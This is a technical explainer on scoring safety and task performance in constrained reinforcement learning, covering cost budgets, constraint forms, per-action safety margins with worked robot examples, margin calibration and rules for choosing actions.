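# Scoring Safety and Task Performance in Constrained Reinforcement Learning Exploration

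## What is being scored, and why safety and reward are kept apart

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number that reflects how well the task is going. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. Most of this training takes place in simulators, where a bad action harms nobody. An agent that learns on a physical machine or among people can do real damage, because it has to try some actions before it can know what they do. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn this way while keeping the harm within limits. Working on it requires scores for harm and for progress, and some way to interpret them together.

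Suppose a small robot has to reach a goal on a floor scattered with fragile vases. *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments with similar robots, for research on safe exploration. The robot can turn and drive forwards or backwards. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one attempt of fixed length, say 1,000 steps, after which the vases move to new positions. At each step the robot receives a reward for getting closer to the goal, with a bonus for arriving, and the sum of these rewards over the episode is its return. Exploration means trying actions whose results the robot cannot yet predict.

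Harm is measured by a separate signal called the cost, which is 1 on any step when the robot touches a vase and 0 otherwise, so the total cost of an episode is the number of steps spent in contact. The designer sets a budget, which is the largest acceptable total cost per episode. Ray and colleagues used 25 in their experiments. Future return and cost can't be observed in advance, so the robot learns to estimate both. A critic is a learned function that estimates one of these from a state and an action, and a safe agent usually has one critic for return and another for cost.

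These pieces make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and the budget. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

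where r and c are the reward and cost at step t, T is the last step of the episode, d is the budget, and the expectation averages over all the episodes that the policy might produce. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. A policy that averages 24 contacts and a return of 15 beats one that averages 10 contacts and a return of 14, because both are within the budget and only return separates them. A policy with 26 contacts is out, whatever it earns.

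### Actions, training runs and algorithms

Three different things can receive a score, and papers on safe exploration move between them without much warning.

The smallest thing to score is a candidate action, which the robot is considering but has not taken. Suppose the cost critic predicts 18 more contacts this episode if the robot turns left and 31 if it drives straight on, while the reward critic predicts further returns of 12 and 15. If none of the budget of 25 contacts has been used, turning left has a safety margin of +7 and driving straight on has a margin of −6. The next is the training run, which covers all of the learning from the first episode to the last. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and tracked return, cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the run's total cost divided by its total number of steps. An algorithm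 is the procedure that generates runs, and its score is an average over many of them, with different robots, tasks and random starting conditions.

A good score for each action does not guarantee a good run. If the score covers only the next step, an action with a 3% chance of contact looks harmless, but 1,000 such actions bring 30 contacts on average. A deeper problem is that an action's safety depends on what the agent does next and how often. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) illustrated this in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* with a small constructed example, counting a policy as safe if the agent could still return to its starting point with a chosen probability. Two policies open with the same action from the same state. One then alternates between two moves and meets the standard when the chosen probability is 0.8. The other repeats a third move until it falls, with certainty,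 into a state that has no exit. The shared opening action is therefore neither safe nor unsafe in itself.

Using a critic to look further ahead helps only to the extent that the critic is accurate. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that existing constrained algorithms often violate their constraints severely during training, and identify cost critics that underestimate costs as a key factor. Such a critic makes all the robot's safety margins look larger than they are.

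A good final policy also doesn't imply a good run. If the robot makes 100 contacts in each of its first 2,000 episodes and 20 in each of the remaining 8,000, its final policy is within the budget, yet the whole run averages 36 contacts per episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety during learning to mean that every policy the agent executes has an expected cost within the budget, which is stricter than limiting either the final policy's cost or the run's average.

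One good run is also weak evidence about the algorithm. Ray and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty on cost during training, against PPO, the same algorithm with no constraint. PPO-Lagrangian kept about 35% of PPO's return on six environments with the simplest robot, but none of it on six with a four-legged robot.

### The case against a penalty in the reward

A simpler approach uses no separate cost. For each contact, the designer subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, then has an ordinary algorithm maximise the result. Ray and colleagues object first that there is no formula for converting a desired level of safety into the right penalty, or at least none that a designer could check before training.

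To see why, suppose the robot has three possible policies. Cutting straight through the vases earns a return of 20 with 60 contacts per episode, weaving between them earns 14 with 20 contacts, and keeping to the empty edge of the floor earns 6 with none. With a penalty of λ per contact, the three scores are 20 − 60λ, 14 − 20λ and 6. Cutting through scores highest if λ is below 0.15, weaving does between 0.15 and 0.4, and keeping to the edge does above 0.4. A designer who wants at most 25 contacts but as much return as possible within that limit needs a λ between 0.15 and 0.4. But that range depends on the returns and contact counts of policies that do not exist until training is over, and a different floor plan would change it. In a CMDP, the designer sets the limit of 25 contacts directly.

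Their other objection concerns the time before the robot has learned anything. A λ of 0.3 makes weaving the best policy in the end, but does not limit how many vases the robot knocks over before it learns this. The complaint about penalties is fair, though a CMDP does not solve the problem by itself. As Ray and colleagues acknowledge, the formula above defines which policies are acceptable but gives no method for staying among them during training, so an algorithm has to supply one. The CMDP does provide a stated limit against which anyone can check the training run.

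Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, strengthen the argument about choosing λ with an example from outside reinforcement learning. A systematic search for the penalty that would set at least half of a neural network's weights to zero took seven full training runs, where a constrained method can reach the target in one. They also point to accountability, since raising a budget from 25 to 40 is a visible decision to accept more harm, while lowering λ from 0.3 to 0.1 can have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

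Sometimes no penalty works. If weaving earned 10 instead of 14 in the example, it would beat cutting through only if λ were above 0.25, and beat the edge only if λ were below 0.2, so it would never win. The best solution to the CMDP would then be a policy that randomises. If the robot cuts through in 5 episodes out of 12 and keeps to the edge in the other 7, it averages exactly 25 contacts and a return of about 11.8. One value of λ, about 0.233, gives this mixture the top score, but pure cutting through and pure edge-hugging get the same score, so an ordinary algorithm could settle on any of them. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that even with the ideal multiplier, the merged problem can have many solutions that do not solve the original one.

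In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same failure in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible between them, and no fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that it learns this. They also show that adjusting the weights during training does not generally converge to a single good policy, although the agent meets the requirements over the long run if the adjustment never stops. Separating cost from reward therefore states the problem correctly, but some of the difficulty of solving it remains.

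Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences for which nobody can specify a threshold, such as a mild wish for smoother driving. But Ray and colleagues observe that a safety requirement tends to have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A budget marks that point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding the robot for lowering the cost past it.

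### When the cost function is wrong

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning reply that it only moves the problem from the reward function to the cost function. Designers write faulty rewards that agents exploit, and they can get costs wrong too. In a harmless example, Safety Gym's easier goal-reaching environments include a vase but deliberately assign no cost to hitting it, so a robot could smash the vase in every episode and keep a perfect safety score.

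Ray and colleagues answer that constraints are compatible with the usual remedy of learning what people want from their judgements instead of writing it down by hand, because the techniques that learn a reward from human data can also learn a cost. They also conjecture that splitting the specification into things to do and things not to do makes it easier to learn and to reuse on other tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both.

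The conjecture is plausible, but learned costs have faults of their own. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) studied costs learned from people's comparisons between pairs of episodes. Comparisons rank the episodes but give little information about how much worse the bad ones are. Real costs tend to have a long tail, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit more. The standard learning method produces a roughly symmetric distribution and so underestimates the average cost. On a goal-reaching task with a cost limit of 20, an agent trained this way ended with a true cost of about 27, although its learned cost was within the limit. An agent trained on the true cost function ended at 20.7. A modified method, which pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes further above the limit, reduced the true cost to 18.5 with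 almost no loss of return. Another existing method was too cautious, with a true cost of 8.2 and about a quarter of the return. All these results assume that human judgements are consistent and free of noise.

So the critics are right that a constraint is only as good as its cost function, but keeping cost separate from reward makes errors in that function easier to find. Li and colleagues could measure the error because cost had its own scale and limit. In a merged reward, an underestimated harm would be hard to tell from a small penalty weight λ.

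### Forms of constraint

The mixed policy from the earlier example meets its budget of 25 contacts, but it still runs through the vases in 5 out of 12 episodes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the designer meant by safe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven forms of constraint, and other papers add limits on the worst outcomes. Four families matter most for choosing a metric. The last column of the table applies each one to the mixed policy, assuming every bad episode has exactly 60 contacts.

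| Constraint | What it limits | What to measure | The mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Average cost per episode | Mean cost over many episodes | 25, within budget |
| Probability of any violation | Chance that an episode contains an unsafe step | Share of episodes with a contact | 42% |
| Limit at every step | Cost of each single step | Number of steps over the limit | 60 in each bad episode, if the limit is zero |
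| Worst tail | Average cost of the worst episodes | Mean cost of the worst 10% | 60 |

The expected total is the most common choice, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the return, so existing algorithms are easy to apply to it. Its weakness, shown in the table, is that a policy can meet the limit by balancing rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs (*SteinGate*, 2026).

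Limits on the worst tail address this directly. The usual measure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) defines for a total cost C as

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{u}\Big\{u+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-u)^{+}\big]\Big\},$$

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. In words, it is the average cost in the worst 1 − α of episodes, so α = 0.9 picks out the worst tenth. Ray and colleagues use α for the size of the bad fraction itself, and anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which convention applies.

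A limit on expected cost can sometimes stand in for a limit on probability. The chance that an episode contains any unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 contacts per episode guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain one. A budget of 25 gives no such guarantee. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the reverse does not hold, so a low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected cost. A robot that makes 60 contacts in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest has a violation probability of 1%, but its expected count is 0.6, twelve times the budget of 0.05.

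Stricter forms require the total cost to stay within the budget in every episode, or the cost at every step to stay under a limit. Wachi and colleagues note that these forms usually increase safety but lower return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs expected-cost budgets with CMDP algorithms, and rules that must hold in every state with methods such as shields, which block an unsafe action before the robot takes it.

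Wachi and colleagues show that a budget on the total that must hold in every episode is equivalent to limiting each step to whatever budget remains. A robot that has used up its 25 contacts may take only actions that cause no further contact until the episode ends. It may have no such action left, for instance if it is already sliding towards a vase, so a useful score for a candidate action has to account for what could happen after the next step.

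## Measuring the safety margin of a single action

A safety margin is the gap between a prediction about an action's consequences and a limit the designer has set. The vase-avoiding robot's margins were numbers of contacts. Other margins are probabilities or distances, and a margin of 0.1 in one unit cannot be compared with 0.1 in another. Researchers use five main types of margin.

| What the margin measures | Unit | What it takes to compute |
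|---|---|---|
| Budget left after past cost and predicted future cost | Cost, such as contacts | Recorded costs and a cost critic with an uncertainty estimate |
| Chance of avoiding failure for a set number of steps | Probability | Many episodes, including failures |
| Closest future approach to danger | Distance, usually rescaled | A reading of the distance to danger at every step |
| Cautious estimate of an unknown safety measurement | Unit of the measurement | Noisy measurements, a safe starting point and an assumption about smoothness |
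| Relative chance of surviving in the long run | Ratio between actions | Recorded steps, including failures |

### Budget left over

The simplest budget margin uses a critic that predicts the future cost of the agent's current policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, make a different prediction in their algorithm, SOOPER. Their agent has a fallback policy, a known cautious policy that takes over when the agent's own choice fails the safety test. SOOPER predicts what the episode would cost if the agent took the candidate action once and then left everything else to the fallback policy. The margin at step t is

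$$m(s,a) = d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k - \gamma^t\,\bar{Q}(s,a),$$

where d is the budget, the sum is the cost already spent, and Q̄ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later costs less weight. If the margin is positive, the agent takes the action, and otherwise the fallback policy acts. The agent can therefore try things that the fallback policy would avoid, as long as the fallback policy could still finish the episode within the budget.

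The pessimism comes from a learned model of the environment. SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the next state, and the standard deviation σ of their predictions measures how uncertain the model is. The cost estimate adds a penalty for this uncertainty at every future step:

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,(c_k + \kappa\,\sigma_k)\Big].$$

The weight κ sets how pessimistic the estimate is. Small penalties add up, so if κσ is 0.02 at each of the next 50 steps, the estimate rises by about one contact. Searching all the plausible models for the most dangerous one would be intractable, but Wendl and colleagues prove that the penalised estimate is at least as high as the worst case such a search would find.

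Wendl and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, every training episode has an expected cost within the budget. The proof assumes a safe fallback policy, known limits on how sharply the environment responds to actions, and error bars that contain the true dynamics. In the implementation, the error bars are the spread of the networks' predictions. They found this spread reliable in practice, but the proof does not guarantee that it is wide enough.

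A simplified example shows how pessimism affects a choice between four actions. The robot has a budget of 10 contacts and has already made 4, so 6 remain. The example ignores discounting and adds two standard deviations to the expected future cost.

| Action | Task value | Expected future cost | Standard deviation | Expected margin | Pessimistic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
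| B | 70 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 85 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| D | 100 | 9 | 1 | −3 | −5 |

On expected cost alone, A, B and C are safe. Pessimism changes C's rating from safe to unsafe, although its expected cost is only one contact higher than B's. C fails the test when pessimism exceeds half a standard deviation, whereas B passes up to four standard deviations.

C and D both have negative margins, D because it is probably dangerous and C mostly because its cost is uncertain. If more data cut C's standard deviation from 2 to 0.4 and left its expected cost at 5, its pessimistic margin would rise to 0.2 and the action would become available. The same reduction in uncertainty would not make D available.

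### Probability of failing soon

Adding up cost works well for harms that accumulate, such as contacts with vases. When a single failure ends the episode, as when a walking robot falls, it is more useful to predict the probability of completing the next H steps without failing. The margin is this probability minus the lowest one the designer will accept. For example, if the predicted probability is 0.97 and the designer requires at least 0.95, the margin is 0.02.

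Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic of this type for a simulated four-legged robot. They labeled each recorded step 1 if the robot stayed up for the next H steps and 0 if it fell, then trained neural networks to predict the label from the state and action. A fall long after an action is weak evidence against it, so they multiplied the weight of a failure by 0.95 for each step of delay. A fall 20 steps later therefore counts 0.36 times as much as an immediate one. Falls also become rare as the robot improves, so they stored them separately and drew 80% of each training batch from that store. The final prediction is the average of the two lowest predictions from five networks.

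These choices help the critic detect failures but distort its probabilities. A network trained mostly on failures will tend to predict failure too often in ordinary operation. Its output is a danger score that can be used as a probability only after someone has compared it with real failure rates.

The designer also has to choose the horizon, H. A short horizon misses falls that begin with a small stumble, while a long one is harder to learn. Ju and colleagues trained on flat ground and tested on uneven ground with stronger pushes. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best in those tests. At 50 steps, the critic's estimates were too conservative and performance tended to drop.

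Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. On flat ground, their critic gave an average of 30 steps' warning, compared with 12 for SafeFall. It missed 8.0% of unsafe episodes, while SafeFall missed 16.8%, but it raised false alarms in 7.4% of safe episodes, compared with 1.6% for SafeFall. SafeFall's shorter warning time is partly by design, because it labels only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. The absolute figures also need caution, because error rates this low would imply that both predictors were right more than 80% of the time, but the reported accuracy is about 62% for each.

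### Closest approach to danger

A label that records only whether the robot failed does not distinguish a near miss from an easy success. If the robot can sense how close it is to danger, it can also learn from near misses. Reachability analysis uses this information to predict how close the robot will come to danger at the worst point on the path ahead.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) applies the idea to a cart that balances a pole. An episode fails if the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre or the pole tilts by more than 0.41 radians, about 23 degrees. The paper rescales position and tilt so that each is −1 in the middle of its range and 0 at the limit, and the danger reading h is the larger of the two values. If the cart is 1.8 metres from the centre, its position value is −0.25. If the pole is also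 tilted by 0.369 radians, its tilt value is −0.1, so h is −0.1.

The reachability value of an action is the highest h on the path that follows it, and the safety margin is the negative of that value. If h will be −0.6, −0.2, −0.05 and −0.5 over the next four steps and lower after that, the margin is 0.05. A sum of costs would let the safe steps dilute the dangerous one, whereas a maximum does not. The critic learns the value by moving its estimate R(s, a) towards

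$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s') + \gamma\,\max\big(h(s'),\,R(s',a')\big),$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues train it to predict a whole range of outcomes instead of one average, then use the mean of the worst 10%.

They also tried a margin based on time, by estimating how many steps the fallback policy would need to return to a safe region. Once failure is inevitable, no number of steps is enough, but a neural network's output varies smoothly, so it gives these states estimates similar to those of nearby recoverable states. Adding the distance measure helped, but distance alone gave catastrophic results in preliminary tests, so the evidence favours using it as a second check on the time estimate.

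A control barrier condition is a close relative of reachability that looks only one step ahead. It limits how much of the remaining safety an action may use up. If B(s) is a safety value and b is its lowest acceptable level, the next state must satisfy

$$B(s') \ge B(s) - \eta\,\big(B(s) - b\big).$$

The margin is the amount by which the predicted B(s′) exceeds the right-hand side. With η = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which Ju and colleagues chose for their critic, a value of 0.9 may fall to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, approaching 0.5 but never crossing it.

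This works only if every state on the safe side has at least one action that passes. A system that always takes such an action never leaves the safe side, a property called forward invariance. Plain distance is often a poor choice for B, because a car one metre from a wall still has a positive distance even when it is going too fast to stop. Ju and colleagues combine the barrier condition with a critic that predicts several steps ahead, because such a critic takes speed into account.

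A designer can sometimes prove in advance that every available action keeps the system safe, and then no margin is needed while it runs. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated quadcopter. The agent can explore only among controller settings that have been proven safe, and the proof requires a good mathematical model of the aircraft.

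### Confidence bounds on an unknown safety function

Safe Bayesian optimisation deals with problems in which each action is a complete trial, such as running a machine with a new controller setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the usual starting point, in which an unknown function gives the safety of every setting, each trial returns a noisy measurement of the tested setting's safety, and the designer knows one safe setting.

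A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses these measurements to predict the safety of untried settings. For a setting x, it gives a mean and a variance,

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\nu\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\nu\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x),$$

where y holds the measurements and ν is the noise variance. The function k, called the kernel, states how similar two settings are. The vector **k**(x) compares x with every tried setting, and the matrix **K** compares the tried settings with one another. The standard deviation σ is small near settings that have been tried and grows further away.

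The margin is the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) minus the required safety level, where μ(x) is the mean, σ(x) is the standard deviation, and a larger β is more cautious. If the requirement is 3, the mean 5 and the standard deviation 0.6, the margin is 0.8 with β = 2 and −0.4 with β = 4. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this type, tries only settings it can certify as safe using such a lower bound and a limit on how fast safety can change between neighbouring settings.

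### Long-run survival

A fixed horizon says nothing about failures that come just after it, but removing the horizon creates a different problem. Nearly every machine that operates with random disturbances will fail eventually, so its chance of surviving forever is zero whatever it does now. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, compare actions by how the chance of survival shrinks over time. When t is large,

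$$P(\text{no failure by step } t \mid s,a) \approx C\,\psi(s,a)\,\rho^{t}.$$

The survival rate ρ is the share of the remaining probability that survives each further step. It is a property of the policy the agent follows afterwards, so it is the same for every candidate action. The score ψ distinguishes one action from another, and C is a constant.

Suppose a robot is either on open floor or beside a vase, and one contact counts as failure. From open floor, it stays there with probability 0.98 and drifts towards the vase with probability 0.02. Beside the vase, it returns to open floor with probability 0.5, stays put with probability 0.4 and hits the vase with probability 0.1. The chances of remaining safe form a matrix,

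$$\begin{pmatrix}0.98 & 0.02\\ 0.5 & 0.4\end{pmatrix},$$

whose largest eigenvalue is ρ ≈ 0.9968. The matching eigenvector gives open floor a score of 1 and the position beside the vase a score of 0.84. The chance of surviving 100 steps is about 73% from open floor and 61% from beside the vase. After 1,000 steps the chances are only 3.9% and 3.3%, but their ratio is still 0.84. An action that leads to the vase is therefore 84% as safe in the long run as one that stays on open floor.

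EigenSafe learns ρ and ψ from recorded steps, without a model of the environment or a discount factor. It adjusts them until the score after each step equals ρ times the score before it, where the score after a failure is zero. The scores have no natural safety limit, so Jang and colleagues choose a target survival rate ρ₀ close to 1 and require the expected next score to be at least ρ₀ times the current score. This requirement works like a barrier condition, and meeting it everywhere keeps the policy's survival rate at or above the target.

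Jang and colleagues compared EigenSafe with three other methods on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and carrying a ball on a walking robot. The other methods were RESPO, which uses a reachability critic, EFPPO, which searches over possible cost budgets, and one that ignores safety. EigenSafe struck a better balance between reward and steps survived on all four tasks. They attribute this to more accurate safety estimates, but they compared complete algorithms, which also differ in other ways. The result is therefore stronger evidence for EigenSafe as a whole than for the claim that its margins are more accurate than reachability margins.

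Their experiment with a real robot arm tests the score more directly. The arm had to pour a bowl of almonds into a pan without spilling any. A fixed policy proposed 50 actions at a time, and the experiment varied only the rule for choosing among them. Choosing actions with higher scores generally led to more safe and successful attempts, although Jang and colleagues ran just 20 trials per rule. The critic had learned from 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures, a far larger share of failures than a safely exploring agent would collect.

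### How margins go wrong

The critic most needs examples of failure, but it gets fewer of them as the agent gets better at avoiding failure. Jang and colleagues warn that EigenSafe can overestimate safety early in training and may struggle to distinguish safe regions from those where it has little data.

The cart experiment shows how much the training data matters. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four fallback policies with their critics, then used each in three exploration runs of 500,000 steps. One policy produced no mistakes in any run, while the worst produced more than 25. With the researchers' preferred thresholds, every mistake happened after the fallback policy had taken over, so the critics had detected the danger too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed sharply beforehand, which suggests that their training data included few similar situations. A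 pessimistic margin could have used that difference as a warning.

Choosing the action with the largest margin makes such errors worse, because a large margin is often the result of a large error. In the almond experiment, the highest-scoring of the 50 actions broke the general pattern by doing worse than its score suggested, and the tenth-highest worked best. Jang and colleagues explain that the top-scoring actions were more likely to be unlike anything in the data.

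Discounting can hide harm that is far in the future. With γ = 0.99, 20 contacts that happen 300 steps from now count as about one immediate contact. SOOPER's guarantee applies to this discounted total, so a designer who cares about the actual number of contacts has to check it separately.

Discounting also affects reachability critics. Suppose a robot's danger reading stays at −0.6 until an action raises it past the limit to +0.1. Under the learning rule above, an action k steps before the fatal one has a value of −0.6 + 0.7γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and k = 100, the margin is 0.34, even though the path leads to certain failure. The margin turns negative only about 15 steps before the fatal action, when it may be too late to avoid failure. A discount factor closer to 1 gives an earlier warning but usually makes the critic slower and less stable to train.

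Uncertainty estimates that are too narrow are harder to notice. If the true standard deviation of action B in the table were 1.5 instead of 0.5, its pessimistic margin would be −1, and the test would have approved an unsafe action. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this kind of error leads to harm. SafeOpt's theory includes a formula for β, but it often gives values so large that the algorithm cannot explore. Programmers have replaced it with a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4.

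Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with β = 2, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. They then used a tighter formula that is still valid,

$$\beta = N + \frac{r}{\sqrt{\nu}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\big(\mathbf{I}+\tfrac{1}{\nu}\mathbf{K}\big)\Big)},$$

where r limits the size of the noise and δ is the acceptable chance that the bound fails. N is an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of how complicated the function is. With the correct norm and δ = 0.01, no run was unsafe.

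A β of 2 is less cautious over a whole run than for a single prediction. A normally distributed value has only a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below its mean, but a run is safe only if every prediction it relies on holds. Across 20 independent predictions, the chance of at least one such error is about 37%.

The valid formula depends on the norm of the safety function, which nobody knows how to work out in advance for a real safety function. Fiedler and colleagues entered 2.5 when the true norm was 10, and 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe, although the chosen δ allowed for about 100. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) adds that the guarantee also depends on the choice of kernel and how well its settings fit the problem.

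Fiedler and colleagues propose a margin that replaces the Gaussian process with a limit E on the measurement noise and a limit L on how fast safety can change. If a trial gave a measurement y, a setting at distance D from the tested one has a margin of y − E − LD minus the required level. With a measurement of 5, noise of at most 0.5, a slope of at most 2 and a requirement of 3, every setting within a distance of 0.75 is safe. This is certain if both limits are correct, and engineers are more likely to know a maximum slope than a norm. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) makes no assumptions about the safety function, but its method allows violations at a nonzero rate that the designer chooses.

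### Checking margins against what happens

A margin is calibrated if its predictions match what happens. When the margin is a probability, an evaluator can check this by grouping similar predictions and comparing them with each group's failure rate.

| Predicted chance of failure | Cases | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 10% | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| 40% | 100 | 35 | 35% |

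The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8 percentage points. This average looks small even though the actions in the top row, which a cautious agent would take, fail two and a half times as often as predicted. An evaluator should therefore look at the accepted actions separately.

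*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) found that uncalibrated predictors for camera-controlled vehicles and a pole-balancing cart were often overconfident about whichever outcome they rated more likely. One remedy was isotonic regression, which replaces each prediction with an observed rate while keeping the predictions in the same order. Recalibration consistently reduced the error, even for predictions far into the future.

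Other margins need different comparisons. For a budget margin, the evaluator can repeat an action from the same state many times and average the cost that follows. If action B's future cost averages 5.6 over many repeats, its pessimistic estimate of 5 was too low. A single costly episode is weak evidence of this, because the standard deviation in the table describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread between episodes. For a reachability margin, the evaluator compares the predicted worst reading with the worst one reached. For EigenSafe, the evaluator checks whether the share of surviving episodes eventually shrinks by the factor ρ at each step. In all these comparisons, after taking the action, the agent must follow the policy that the margin assumes, which for SOOPER is the fallback policy.

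Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% takes around 3,000 trials without a failure. Real operation also produces no data on actions the test rejected, so checking whether those rejections were necessary requires a simulator or a deliberately staged hazard.

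A designer can move the threshold to allow for errors in the probabilities instead of correcting them. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) did this for a robot that pours rice, aiming to miss no more than 12% of the action sequences that would cause a spill. The method collects the failure probabilities that the model predicted for sequences that ended in a spill, then sets the threshold so that about 12% of those probabilities fall below it. With 50 spills, the threshold would be roughly the sixth-lowest prediction.

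The resulting threshold was 0.24 for a controller with several kinds of sensor, but only 0.02 for one that relied on camera images. The camera-based controller must switch to its fallback policy even when the predicted chance of a spill is 3%, because its model had made similarly low predictions before real spills. Both thresholds hold only for situations like those in the calibration data. An agent encounters different situations as it learns, so its margins need rechecking during training.

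## Combining safety and task value to choose an action

The agent needs a rule for choosing an action based on task value and safety margin, and two reasonable rules can choose different actions from the same numbers. The four actions from the earlier example show this. The robot has 6 contacts left in its budget, and the pessimistic cost is the expected cost plus two standard deviations. The last column gives the probability that the action's true expected cost is at most 6, assuming each cost estimate is normally distributed.

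| Action | Task value | Expected cost | Pessimistic cost | Chance of fitting the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 | 3 | almost 100% |
| B | 70 | 4 | 5 | 99.997% |
| C | 85 | 5 | 9 | 69% |
| D | 100 | 9 | 11 | 0.1% |

Each of the four is the best choice under at least one of the rules below.

### Filtering by margin

The most direct procedure is to discard every candidate with a negative margin and choose the remaining candidate with the highest task value. With expected margins, the robot discards D and takes C. With pessimistic margins, it also discards C and takes B.

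A filter doesn't require the designer to decide how much task value would justify a contact. The robot would refuse D even if its task value were 1,000. But a filter ignores the size of a positive margin, so the robot would choose an action with a task value of 71 and a margin of 0.01 over B, which has a margin of 1. An agent that maximises task value inside a filter therefore tends to operate close to the limit, where a small error in the cost critic can cause a violation.

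A logarithmic barrier discourages this by scoring each action as

$$V + w \ln m,$$

where V is the task value, m is the pessimistic margin and w is a weight. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, and it is undefined for C and D, whose margins are negative, so those two are out. B scores 70 + w ln 1 = 70 and A scores 50 + w ln 3. The robot takes B until w passes about 18.2, and A after that. Changing the unit of cost adds the same constant to every score, so it leaves the choice alone. The weight still has to suit the scale of the task values.

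*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) emphasizes the margin much more. Its critic estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Training raises the estimate for actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions already in the data, so unfamiliar actions look riskier than they probably are. At each step the agent draws 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not that risk is within a threshold ε.

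If the policy proposes all four actions in the table, this rule selects A. Task value affects only how often the policy proposes each action, and this matters little with 100 draws, because an action with a 5% chance per draw appears at least once in 99.4% of batches. The paper's pseudocode describes a milder rule: the agent draws one action at a time and takes the first that passes. With pessimistic margins, the agent would then choose A or B, and mostly B if the policy has learned to prefer higher task values.

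The threshold depends on how the agent has been doing:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V}),$$

where χ is the acceptable probability of failure per episode, V̂ is the failure rate in the previous round of training and γ is the discount factor. With χ = 0.1, V̂ = 0.06 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0004. If the failure rate climbs above χ, the threshold becomes negative. No probability can pass it, and the agent takes the lowest-risk sample in every state until the failure rate comes down.

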